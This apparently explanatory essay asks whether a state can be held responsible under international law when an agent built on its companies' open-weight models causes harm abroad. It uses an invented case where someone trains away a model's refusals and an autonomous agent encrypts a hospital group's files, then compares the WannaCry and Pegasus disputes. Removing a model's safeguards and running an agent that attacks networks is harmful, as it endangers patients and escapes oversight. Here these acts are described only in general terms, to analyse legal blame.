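# Blaming a country for harm done by agents built on its open-weight AI models

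## Who could be blamed when a downloaded model causes harm abroad

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change it. The best-known families are Qwen and DeepSeek from China and Llama from the United States. People use these models to build agents, which use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. An agent can cause harm far from the country where its model was developed. The harmed country might then blame the person who ran the agent, the company whose computers it ran on, the developer of the model, or the developer's home country.

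In a hypothetical case, a Chinese company publishes a large model. Someone using a pseudonym downloads it, trains it further until it no longer refuses requests to attack computers, and uploads the result. A second person downloads this altered version, connects it to a free program that lets a model run commands, and rents servers in a third country under a false name. This person instructs the agent to find badly protected networks and make money from them. Nine days later, the agent gets into the network of a hospital group in a fourth country and encrypts its files. Doctors have no patient records or scans for four days, and ambulances go elsewhere. The police in the third country seize the servers and find the altered model, the instruction and a log of the agent's commands. Nobody ever identifies the second person, and the police do not learn which country that person was in. Nothing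 on the servers' disks shows whether the person knew that the target was a hospital.

### From weights to an agent

A model's weights, or parameters, are a very large set of numbers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the values that determine how a model weighs the different parts of its input. Training sets these values, at great expense, and they contain whatever the model has learned. Developers publish the weights by putting the file on a public site, most often the repository Hugging Face, where anyone can copy it. They often keep back the training data and the full code, so a downloader can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Özcan and colleagues therefore prefer the term "open-weight" to "open-source".

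Nobody can recall a file of this kind once it is released. Anyone who has it can also train away the model's refusals with little money or effort, because the refusals come from the same numbers as everything else the model does. In the hospital case somebody did this on purpose, but it also happens by accident. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

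Once a developer has released a model, the licence is its only means of limiting how people use it, and a weak one. Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military projects used it anyway. Chinese developers mostly do not try to impose such limits. Of the 178 larger Chinese models that Hugging Face tracked, 59 percent carried the Apache 2.0 licence and 22 percent the MIT licence, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily report republished by CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. Both licences let people modify a model and sell what they make from it.

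A model alone only produces outputs. *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, gives the example of a coding agent. The model can write a command to a database, but whether the command runs depends on the tools and permissions that the agent's builder has provided, and on what the computer, the network and the database allow. An agent therefore also needs an agent framework, the program that passes the goal to the model, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and repeats the process. It needs computing power too, which for a large model means specialised processors that few individuals own but many companies rent out. The builder will often start from a derivative model, which somebody has made from another model by further training, compression, merging or distillation (training on another model's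 outputs). In the hospital case, a different party supplied each ingredient, and none of them had to know about the others.

### What each candidate could still see or stop

| Candidate for blame | What it controlled beforehand | What it could see, change or stop once the weights were public |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safety testing, the decision to publish | Sees download counts but not use. Can publish a safer version, which nobody has to install |
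| Home country (here China) | Its own laws on testing and release | Can restrain the developer's next release and demand its records. Has no hold on copies abroad |
| Maker of the derivative model | The further training and the second upload | Can delete the upload, but not the copies |
| Framework author | Default tools, and whether a person must approve risky steps | Can change later versions. Normally sees nothing of copies already installed |
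| Compute host (company) | Which customers it accepts, and on what proof of identity | Sees the account, the payments and the traffic. Can switch the servers off |
| Compute host (state) | Its laws on customer checks | Can order the company to shut the servers down and hand over records |
| Operator | The goal, the permissions, any limits on targets | Can watch and stop the agent at any time |
| Operator's state | Whatever hold it has over the operator | Can arrest the operator, if it knows of them. May have given the orders |

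During the nine days before the attack, only the operator and the compute host could have stopped the agent directly. The host would probably have needed a tip, since companies that rent out servers do not ordinarily read what their customers run on them. Hugging Face could have taken down the altered model's page, but anyone who had already downloaded the file would still have had it. The developer and China had no way to shut the agent down.

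If the model had been closed, users could have reached it only through its provider's servers. Each time the agent needed its next command, the request would have gone to the provider, which could have logged it, traced the account, refused to answer or closed the account. The provider could also have altered the model for every user at once. A criminal can get round some of these controls with stolen accounts, but the provider would still have had nine days of requests to notice, and it would have been easier to blame if it had missed them.

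Many people who use an open-weight model pay a company to run it for them, and that company can keep logs and close accounts much as a closed provider can. This traffic is large. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily (人民日报). An attacker who takes some care will avoid these services and rent bare servers instead, as the attacker in the hospital case did.

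The dri.es essay argues that blame should closely track this kind of control, and that several parties can share responsibility for one incident because each had a different chance to prevent it. It draws a comparison with Drupal, where someone who runs a fraudulent website on the software is responsible for the fraud, while the project is responsible for how it handles security flaws in its code. On that principle, the operator of the hospital agent bears the most blame, and the person who removed the model's refusals also bears a good deal. The compute host would share the blame if it had ignored a warning. The developer would be responsible for its testing and its decision to publish, but not for anything later.

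That decision may deserve more weight than the principle first appears to give it. The essay concedes that release is effectively irreversible, and that for a model that made catastrophe much easier, it could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. The essay reserves "catastrophe" for mass casualties or comparable systemic harm, and reports no public evidence as of July 2026 that any open-weight model had crossed that line. Four days without records at one hospital group would probably not count as a catastrophe. Even so, a harmed government could reasonably ask what the developer had tested for, and whether the attacker could have done the same with other tools.

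Applying the argument to countries as well as companies takes a further step. In the invented case, China's government could have required a review before the model's release, but it neither trained nor published the model. Blaming it for not requiring a review means claiming that it had a duty to require one. Whether international law contains such a duty is a separate question from who had control over what.

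### Finding out, accusing, and holding a state responsible

"Attribution", the usual word for pinning an act on somebody, covers three activities. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes them. Technical attribution is forensic work on an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure. Political attribution is a public declaration that a state is responsible, often based on intelligence or geopolitical judgement. Legal attribution treats an act or omission as the state's own, under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001 and that most lawyers regard as binding on all states.

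Only the legal kind of blame can support countermeasures, which are steps that would normally break international law but that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer stop. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that a political accusation alone cannot support them.

A government can do any one of these without the others. After the hospital attack, the police might publish a sound report that names the base model and the rented servers, while the government accuses nobody. Or a minister might tell reporters, based only on the model's name, that China had attacked the hospitals. The same reasoning would have led the minister to accuse the United States if the base model had been Llama. Or the government's lawyers might conclude that officials in the third country broke a duty by ignoring a clear warning about the servers, and the government might keep that quiet to protect a trade deal.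 The lawyers would need evidence about those officials, but they would not need to know who the operator was.

When an agent causes harm, technical investigators also have to identify both the model and whoever ran it, and the two tasks are easy to confuse. Identifying the model can be difficult, particularly if someone has altered it. Even a perfect identification would establish only where the attacker's tool came from.

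### When no operator turns up

Chen and colleagues observe that AI systems may act with little or no direct human intervention, which obscures the human agency on which state responsibility has traditionally depended. The rules mostly hold a state responsible for what certain people do: its officials and soldiers, bodies that its law empowers to exercise public authority, and private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If investigators cannot identify a person who acted, they cannot apply any of these categories.

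Identifying the culprit is already a problem with ordinary hackers, who hide as well, but a self-running agent makes the problem worse in at least two ways. Investigators of ordinary intrusions learn a lot from the hacker's habits, such as working hours, language mistakes and reused tools. An agent works at all hours, and its phrasing and technique come largely from the model and the framework, so investigators would learn much less about the operator from its traces. The agent can also keep working after its operator has lost interest or died, for as long as the server rent is paid.

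The other problem would remain even if the police found their suspect. Suppose the operator works for a state's intelligence service and shows convincingly that the instruction was to make money from weak networks, and that the agent found the hospital through its own search. A crime has certainly occurred, but it is much less clear whether a state directed an attack on a hospital, because no person decided to attack one.

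A government in this position still has a public that wants to know who is responsible. It can identify the compute host, the developer and the developer's home country. The host had the most power to stop the attack, but the model carries the developer's name and the developer's nationality is widely known, so political blame may well fall first on the developer and its home country.

### How widely people download these models

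The number of downloads affects how much a model's nationality can reveal. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and had reached 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Hugging Face's own count for 2026, reported by CCPIT, appears to include more kinds of model, so the two columns below are not comparable.

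| Family | Home country | Cumulative downloads, Lambert and Brand | Downloads in 2026, Hugging Face's August report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 942.1 million by March 2026 | about 2,045 million |
| Llama (Meta) | United States | 476.0 million by March 2026 | 227 million, all Meta models |
| DeepSeek | China | 128.2 million by January 2026 | no figure |
| Google's models | United States | no figure | 418 million |

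Larger download totals have been reported, with less evidence behind them. Alibaba has announced 3 billion downloads for Qwen. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) treats that as a six-month figure, while CCPIT gives it as the cumulative total across all platforms. China's industry ministry puts total downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion, a number that People's Daily (人民日报) presented as a national achievement. A government that takes credit for the spread of its companies' models may find it harder to disown those models after an attack.

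None of these figures is a count of users. Lambert and Brand explain that a download is any request for the model's files, so automated tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate the total, while a company that fetches a model once and runs it on a thousand machines adds only one. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads they tracked. An agent able to break into a hospital would more likely need a large model, and for large models the totals are lower but China's lead is proportionally wider. In the class above 250 billion parameters, eight of the ten most downloaded models in late May 2026 were Chinese, with about 95 million downloads between them. The other two, both versions of Llama 3.1, had about 24.5 million. Newer American releases still have few downloads by comparison. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had reached 2.44 million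 and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B 1.25 million when the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised Hugging Face's autumn report in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

Derivative models matter more for blame, since the hospital agent ran on one. Phoenix reports more than 170,000 derivatives built on Qwen. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the base for 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10 percent in November 2023. If attackers choose their models roughly as other developers do, most agents built on a recent derivative will be based on a Chinese model, whatever country the attacker is in. An investigator who finds Qwen on the seized servers has therefore learned little about the attacker's nationality.

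Even a model's nationality can be hard to state. Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where its developer has its headquarters, which they call an imperfect proxy. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones, according to the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech (*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*). Chinese developers also build on American models. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own R1 model, and people had downloaded the result 4.6 million times by May 2026. If an agent built on it caused harm, both Meta and DeepSeek could be blamed.

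## What international law says about a model's home country

China would almost certainly not be responsible under international law for the attack in the hospital case. The developer was a private company, no Chinese official took part, and no rule makes a state responsible for whatever people abroad do with its companies' products. The state where the servers were located would be easier to hold responsible if its police had ignored a warning. The operator's state would be fully responsible if the operator had been working for it, but nobody knows which state that is.

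These answers come mostly from the International Law Commission's 59 articles of 2001. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces the full text. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations under international law.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) explains that states' obligations come from treaties and custom, while the articles determine when a state has broken one and what follows. No treaty forbids a state from letting its companies publish model weights. A claim against China therefore has trouble meeting the second condition, breach of an obligation, even before the question of whether the attack was China's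 act.

### Whose acts count as a state's

A company's nationality does not satisfy the first condition. The Commission rejected the idea of attributing to a state the conduct of everyone linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation, partly out of respect for the autonomy of people who act on their own account. It also quotes a ruling of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which heard claims arising from the 1979 revolution. The tribunal held that a claimant must "identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". No claimant can do that for the attack itself, because the operator of the hospital agent is unknown.

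Article 4 covers state organs, meaning any part of the government from a ministry down to a city police force. China's AI regulator is a state organ, so if it reviewed the model before release, the review was an act of China, though the attack was not. The third country is likewise responsible for what its police did or failed to do about the servers.

Article 4 would matter most if the operator were an intelligence officer, even if the agent had picked the hospital by itself. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue that the agent's autonomy makes no difference here, because the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state, whatever carried out the individual action. Article 7 supports this view by making a state responsible for officials acting in their official capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey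 orders. The state would not be responsible for the attack if the officer had been running the agent purely for private gain.

Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, reaches a similar result through foreseeability, arguing that a state that deploys an AI tool without adequate testing or supervision should be responsible for the harm it could reasonably have expected, even if nobody intended it. An agent sent to look for badly protected networks will foreseeably find hospitals. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* argues that a state can break its obligations earlier, when it develops or buys a military system that does not comply with them. That argument could apply to China if its armed forces had commissioned the model, but it is hard to see how it would apply to an ordinary commercial release.

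Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they are exercising it. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. Only its policing counts as an act of the state, not its ticket sales. Training a language model and putting it online looks much more like selling tickets. Article 5 could cover some of what a hosting company does because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the law may require internet providers to carry out surveillance. That surveillance would be the state's act, but renting a server to the attacker would still be ordinary business.

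A state is not automatically responsible for the acts of a company it owns. The International Law Commission starts from the position that a company is separate from its owner, even when the owner is a state. Baetens (2021) notes that it is often unclear when a state-owned company's acts are attributable to the state, because much of international law depends on a division between public and private, and these companies have features of both. In one case, the Iran–US Claims Tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. The tribunal did attribute companies' acts to the state in other cases, where the government had used its control of a company to get a particular result.

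### Instruction and effective control

Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case on how much control this takes is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped choose their targets. Nicaragua asked the Court to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. The Court refused, though it held the United States responsible for its own support. To treat the contras' abuses as American conduct, it required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they were committed.

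The Court applied the same test in 2007, when Bosnia claimed that Serbia was responsible for the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of men and boys in 1995. Serbia had supported those forces with money and supplies. As Chen and colleagues explain, the Court required instructions or effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred, so general support for an army was not enough. The Court concluded that the test was not met, according to Cassese (2007) in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. It still found that Serbia had breached the Genocide Convention, though Serbia was not liable for committing genocide, according to the headline of a note from the American Society of International Law, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*.

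The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", in the *Tadić* case of 1999. A state has overall control if it supports an organised armed group and also helps to plan its activities. Some lawyers want to apply this test to hackers, since states often keep their dealings with them informal and deniable. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say that the law accepts this use. They add that the test would miss many hacker groups anyway, because it covers only organised groups.

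Under either test, publishing a model gives an attacker far less support than the contras received. China gave the hospital attacker no money or targets and did not know the attacker existed. According to Chen and colleagues, a state can even fund hackers, supply them with tools or shelter them without their conduct being attributable to it under Article 8.

The effective control test is more likely to matter for the operator's state, if the operator was a contractor. It requires control of the operation from start to finish, including the power to thwart it. An official who watched the agent's log and could stop it at any time would seem to have that power, even though the agent chose each step, but an official who gave a contractor a budget and asked for results would not. If the state gave an instruction, the Commission would ask whether the harmful act was incidental to the mission or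 clearly went beyond it. Encrypting a hospital's files is incidental to an instruction to extort money from weak networks, but would go well beyond an instruction to map them.

Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue, and the International Court of Justice held that this approval made the occupation an act of Iran. The Commission distinguishes adoption from mere endorsement, so approval alone is not usually enough. A Chinese minister who boasts that the world uses Qwen is far from adopting the attack on the hospital. The operator's state would come closer to adopting it if its cyber forces protected the agent from attempts to shut it down.

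Article 16 covers a state that knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act. It does not apply if the operator was a private criminal, because there is no second state to help. If the operator was working for a government, China would be responsible only if its officials knew the circumstances, meant to make the attack easier and contributed significantly to it. Privately giving a foreign intelligence service a specially trained version of the model, while knowing the service's targets, could be evidence of this, but publishing a model for anyone to download is not.

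### The argument from China's National Intelligence Law

Some people think there is no real difference between a Chinese company's acts and the state's, because the company has to do whatever the intelligence services ask. They cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 allows the intelligence services to ask them for that help. American officials cited the law when they urged other governments to keep the equipment maker Huawei out of their mobile networks.

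This argument does not establish attribution under either of the rules it might rely on. Article 5 requires a law that specifically authorises the conduct as an exercise of public authority, and the Commission excludes laws that confer powers on citizens or residents generally. A duty that falls on every organisation and citizen in China therefore does not make any of them a public authority. Article 8 requires instructions that relate to the conduct the harmed state complains of. The power to give such instructions is not enough, and in the hospital case there is no sign that anyone used it.

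The argument is also too broad, because it would make the Chinese state responsible for the acts of every restaurant and football club in the country. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act likewise allows the government to compel American communications companies to help collect intelligence on foreigners, but nobody infers from this that Meta's release of Llama was an act of the American government.

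The law may still have some value as evidence. It makes a secret instruction easier to give and harder for a company to refuse, so an investigator who found other signs of one might take them more seriously. The harmed state would need those other signs, and they would have to relate to the attack itself. Proof that the intelligence services had ordered a back door in the model would not make China responsible for the hospital attack if the attacker never used the back door. The argument from the law is much stronger when a government is choosing software for its own ministries, because it then has reason to worry about what Beijing could demand in future.

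### The duty to prevent harm

A state can also break international law by failing to act, even if nobody knows who caused the harm. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible. Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had not warned the ships. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call this duty due diligence. It requires reasonable efforts, not success, and what is reasonable depends on what the state knew and could do. Britain and Israel have doubted that this is yet a binding rule for cyber operations, while many European governments accept that it is.

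The third country, where the servers stood, most closely resembles Albania in *Corfu Channel*. It would have had both knowledge and capacity if its police had received the servers' address from the harmed country on the third day and done nothing, although they could have ordered the host to switch the machines off. Without a warning it probably had neither, and the Court held in *Corfu Channel* that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge. Even a proven breach might bring little compensation. In 2007 the Court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide, but it awarded no compensation for this because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted the killings.

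The duty is harder to apply to China. The agent ran in a third country, and the attacker probably downloaded the model from Hugging Face, an American company. If the harm came "from" any state's territory, it came from that third country's. The training and the decision to publish took place in China, where officials could have stopped them, but it is not clear what those officials should have known. Albania must have known about particular mines in a particular channel, whereas Chinese officials knew at most that someone would misuse the model, just as American officials did with Llama.

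After a developer releases a model's weights, the home country can still make the developer help investigators recognise the model, but it cannot control the copies. The country therefore has to exercise due diligence almost entirely before release, through testing and perhaps by refusing permission to release the model. States have not agreed on a standard for either.

In a separate set of articles, also from 2001, the Commission dealt with preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. States should assess such activities and authorise them in advance, which is roughly what a critic of China might want for models. However, the articles cover only the risk of harm through an activity's physical consequences, whereas the danger from a published model is almost entirely that somebody will use it. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger that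 the stockpile will blow up, but not the danger that somebody will use the weapons.

| New fact in the hospital case | State concerned | Effect in law |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese state owns the developer | China | None, unless officials used their ownership to bring about the conduct complained of |
| State money paid for the training | China | None by itself. Far heavier support for the contras did not make their abuses American |
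| A ministry ordered the release | China | The release becomes an act of China, but the attack does not. The harmed state must still find an obligation that the release broke |
| Officials released the model in order to equip a particular state's attack | China | Possible responsibility for knowing assistance |
| The police ignored a precise warning about the servers | Third country | Probable breach of due diligence. The state answers for its own failure, not for the attack |
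| The operator was an intelligence officer on duty | Operator's state | The attack is the state's act |
| The operator was a criminal whom the police knew about and left alone | Operator's state | The attack stays private, but the failure to act may be a breach |

A government's own decision would be more open to challenge if it had approved the export of a harmful tool to a named buyer, an issue that arose earlier with commercial spyware. Publishing open weights differs because it involves no named buyer.

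### Suing the developer or the host

The hospital and its patients might have a better chance under private law. They would sue companies, since a suit against China would run into state immunity, as American suits over COVID-19 did. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Models already on the market by then, including the widely downloaded versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, generally remain under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software.

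The new directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It is unclear whether this protects a company such as Alibaba, which gives its weights away but sells access to Qwen models through its cloud business. Under the directive's preamble, supplying software is commercial if the supplier charges a price or, with some exceptions, receives personal data in return. A plain download may involve neither. Llama is arguably not free and open-source software at all, because its licence restricts how people may use it. No court has yet decided these questions. If a company builds non-commercial open-source software into a product it sells, the claim lies against that company, not the volunteers who wrote the software.

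Even if the directive applied, the hospital attack would be an awkward test case. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury and damage to private property. A patient injured by the delay could sue, but the hospital could not recover the cost of restoring its records. The patient would also have to show that the model was defective. The developer would answer that the model refused such requests when it was released, and that a stranger later trained the refusals away. The patient might reply that everyone in the industry knows how cheaply this can be done, so a model that is safe only until somebody alters it is not as safe as the public is entitled to expect. That seems a respectable argument, but a court might hesitate to accept it because it would make almost every capable open-weight model defective.

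Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it can count as its manufacturer, but the person who did so here used a pseudonym. The host rented out machines and did not make the model, so a claim against it would more likely be for ordinary negligence and depend on whether it had ignored a warning. If the developer had no assets in Europe, the patient would also need a Chinese court to enforce the judgment.

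### Proposals for cross-border liability

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a more everyday case, in which a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on Llama and the chatbot gives people wrong advice. The firm's liability in its own country is relatively clear, but Meta's is unsettled. Tran argues that such cases follow from how AI supply chains work and will become more common, and that scholars have focused too much on preventing harm and too little on compensating for it. The European Union's proposal for a separate AI liability directive never became law. Tran draws on vaccine injury schemes, financial regulation, environmental law and nuclear energy for ideas such as strict liability, shared compensation funds and state-backed insurance.

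The nuclear comparison is the most developed of these, because treaties already exist. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant pays for an accident whether or not it was at fault. The conventions "channel" liability to the operator alone, so victims do not need to identify which supplier made the faulty part. The operator must carry insurance, its liability is usually capped, and public money can cover some of the rest.

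Channelling liability works badly for open-weight models. A nuclear plant has a licence and an address, so victims can find its operator. If the law channelled liability to the operator of an agent, victims of the hospital attack would have a claim against someone they could not find. If it channelled liability to the developer, it would do the reverse of the nuclear treaties, which protect the company that designed the reactor. A compensation fund that developers paid into would avoid the need to find the culprit, but states would have to agree on who pays and for which harms. Tran also doubts that taxpayers should underwrite a private technology whose public benefit is less obvious than that of vaccines, and expects rivalry over AI to obstruct any agreement. The paper therefore does not propose a particular institution. A treaty's effect also depends on which states join, and the Soviet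 Union belonged to neither nuclear convention when Chernobyl exploded in 1986.

Only space law comes close to making a home country pay. Under a 1972 convention, a launching state must compensate for damage that its space objects do on the ground, even if it was not at fault. This includes objects that private companies launch from its territory. Governments accepted that rule when very few of them could launch anything. Agreeing to pay for harm from every use of a model that anyone can copy would be a much larger and vaguer risk.

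### What the harmed country may do in return

The harmed country may take countermeasures against China only if China has committed a wrongful act. If it suspended a treaty obligation towards China because the attacker had used a Chinese model, it would itself break international law. An honest mistake would not excuse it, since the International Law Commission states that a government acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk.

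The harmed country could lawfully take countermeasures against the third country if the third country's police really had ignored a warning. It would first have to call on the third country to put matters right, announce what it planned to do and offer to negotiate, although it could take urgent steps to preserve its rights. It might then suspend an agreement between the two countries until the third country paid for the damage it had caused. The measure would have to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and could not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Any negligence by the hospital that contributed to the damage would reduce the compensation. Whether allies may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf is controversial.

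During the attack, the harmed country might have wanted to break into the rented servers and stop the agent. Article 25 might justify this through the plea of necessity, which does not depend on any state having done wrong. The intrusion would have to be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the third country. A hospital group's loss of its patient records might meet the test of peril, but the plea would fail if telephoning the host would have stopped the agent. Self-defence is less likely to apply. It requires an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice judges by its scale and effects, and four days of disruption at one hospital group would probably fall short.

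The harmed country would probably not find a court with jurisdiction over the model's home country. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) states that no state is subject to the Court's jurisdiction without its consent. Neither China nor the United States accepts that jurisdiction in general. The harmed country can use its ordinary criminal law against the operator and request extradition if that person is found.

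The harmed country can also respond in ways that require no proof against anyone. International lawyers call unfriendly but lawful acts, such as cutting back diplomatic contacts or ending voluntary aid, retorsion. Unless a trade agreement or other treaty prohibited it, the country could ban Chinese models from its ministries the morning after the attack. It would not have to claim that China had broken any rule, and it could impose the ban even if its own lawyers had advised that China had not.

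## WannaCry and Pegasus: earlier blame for tools that crossed borders

Two earlier disputes suggest how a harmed country behaves when another state's tool ends up in other hands. In 2017 North Korean hackers built a leaked American exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) into WannaCry, malware that disrupted hospitals across England. In 2021 journalists reported that a foreign government had selected France's president and ministers as targets for Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program. The United States had lost control of its exploit, whereas Israel had licensed the spyware's export. Neither case is an exact precedent for open weights, which a company publishes on purpose.

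### A leaked American exploit

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, used a flaw in Microsoft's Windows to build a hacking tool called EternalBlue. Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) reports that a mysterious group called the Shadow Brokers obtained that tool and others and put them online. CyberScoop dates the publication to April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch on 14 March, but many organisations had not installed it.

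On 12 May 2017, WannaCry began spreading by itself from one unpatched computer to the next, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reported that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The British Foreign Office later gave figures of 300,000 computers and 150 countries. A security researcher activated a kill switch in the malware on the evening of 12 May, but it had already disrupted at least 34 percent of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and other health services. They cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments in a week, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care, according to the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. Nobody had aimed the malware at the health service, but it could spread there because some computers lacked the patch.

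### Blame before anyone knew the culprit

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded on the Sunday in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). He wrote that the attackers had used exploits stolen from the NSA, and compared this to the US military having Tomahawk missiles stolen. He mainly objected to governments stockpiling software flaws instead of reporting them to the companies that can fix them. He also accepted that Microsoft had the first responsibility for security, and reminded customers to install their updates. Microsoft had an obvious interest in drawing attention to the NSA because it had sold the flawed software, but his complaint was fair.

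Vladimir Putin went further the next day, when a journalist in Beijing asked about suspicions that Russia was behind the attack. According to the Kremlin's *[Putin] Replies to journalists’ questions* (2017), he said Microsoft had "pinned the blame on US security agencies". He added that genies created in secret laboratories can turn on their creators, and complained that Washington had rejected a Russian proposal for a cybersecurity agreement.

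Smith had said that the exploit came from the NSA, not that the NSA had carried out the attack. Putin blurred this distinction with the word "culprits", and the German broadcaster DW dropped it in its headline, *Putin: US behind global cyberattack* (2017). A minister who accused China of the hospital attack because the police had found a Chinese model would be making the same mistake.

The White House replied on the same Monday through Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser. In the transcript published by American Rhetoric, Bossert says the exploit was only one part of a much larger tool that the culprits, not the US government, had put together. When a reporter asked who the culprits were, he said, "We don't know." The developer of an open-weight model could make almost the same defense after an attack, since somebody else would have built the agent. Bossert was right about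 who assembled WannaCry, but he did not answer Smith's complaint that the NSA had kept a dangerous flaw to itself and then lost control of the exploit.

### After governments named North Korea

British officials publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in October 2017, according to The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack*. The United States followed on 18 and 19 December. Bossert told a White House briefing that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and agreed with it. The Australian Government (2017) issued its own condemnation the next day, citing advice from its intelligence agencies.

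Bossert described evidence that came mainly from comparing WannaCry's infrastructure and methods with those of earlier North Korean attacks, not from the exploit's origin. The hackers had taken parts from several places, and analysts identified them by how they combined those parts. An investigator with only the exploit would have traced the attack to the United States. Investigators could make the same mistake with an AI agent, whose traces would reveal less about its operator.

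A reporter asked whether the hackers were contractors or part of the North Korean government. Bossert said he saw no distinction, since everything in North Korea happens at its leaders' direction. This may be a reasonable belief about North Korea, but it would not satisfy the effective control test. Bossert also said the government had directed this attack. That would satisfy the test if the evidence supported it, but he kept much of the evidence secret.

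At the same briefing, another reporter asked how much the NSA was to blame. Bossert answered, "No, not at all," although he conceded that the government needed to protect its tools better. He said the government disclosed almost 90 percent of the flaws it found and kept the rest for national security. He added that Smith now stood with him. Microsoft had itself traced the attack to hackers linked to North Korea, so it had shifted at least some of its attention from the source of the exploit to the people who used it.

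North Korea suffered little in return. Bossert admitted that Washington had not much pressure left to apply. Britain later imposed sanctions on Chosun Expo, an organisation linked to the hackers, and in February 2021 it supported American charges against North Korean hackers, according to its cybersecurity agency (NCSC, 2021). The United States suffered even less. It was criticised at home and abroad, and in November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. No government appears to have demanded compensation from Washington or imposed sanctions on it.

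The case against the United States was in some ways stronger than a case against China over Qwen would be. The NSA is an organ of the state, so a claimant would not have had to prove a link between the government and a private developer. But the claimant would still have struggled to find an obligation that the NSA had broken, because no treaty requires a government to report software flaws, and the NSA did not knowingly help North Korea.

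This offers China only limited reassurance. Several of the governments most vocal about WannaCry were American allies that relied partly on American intelligence to identify the culprit, and they would be less inclined to give China the benefit of the doubt. The culprit in 2017 was also a state they were already willing to condemn. If nobody had found out who released WannaCry, criticism of the NSA might have lasted much longer.

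### A licensed Israeli product

Pegasus is spyware that can take over a phone and read its contents. Its maker, the Israeli company NSO Group, says it is intended for vetted police and intelligence agencies, and Israel's Defence Ministry oversees its export (Euronews, 2021). The Israeli state therefore made a decision about the buyer in each foreign sale.

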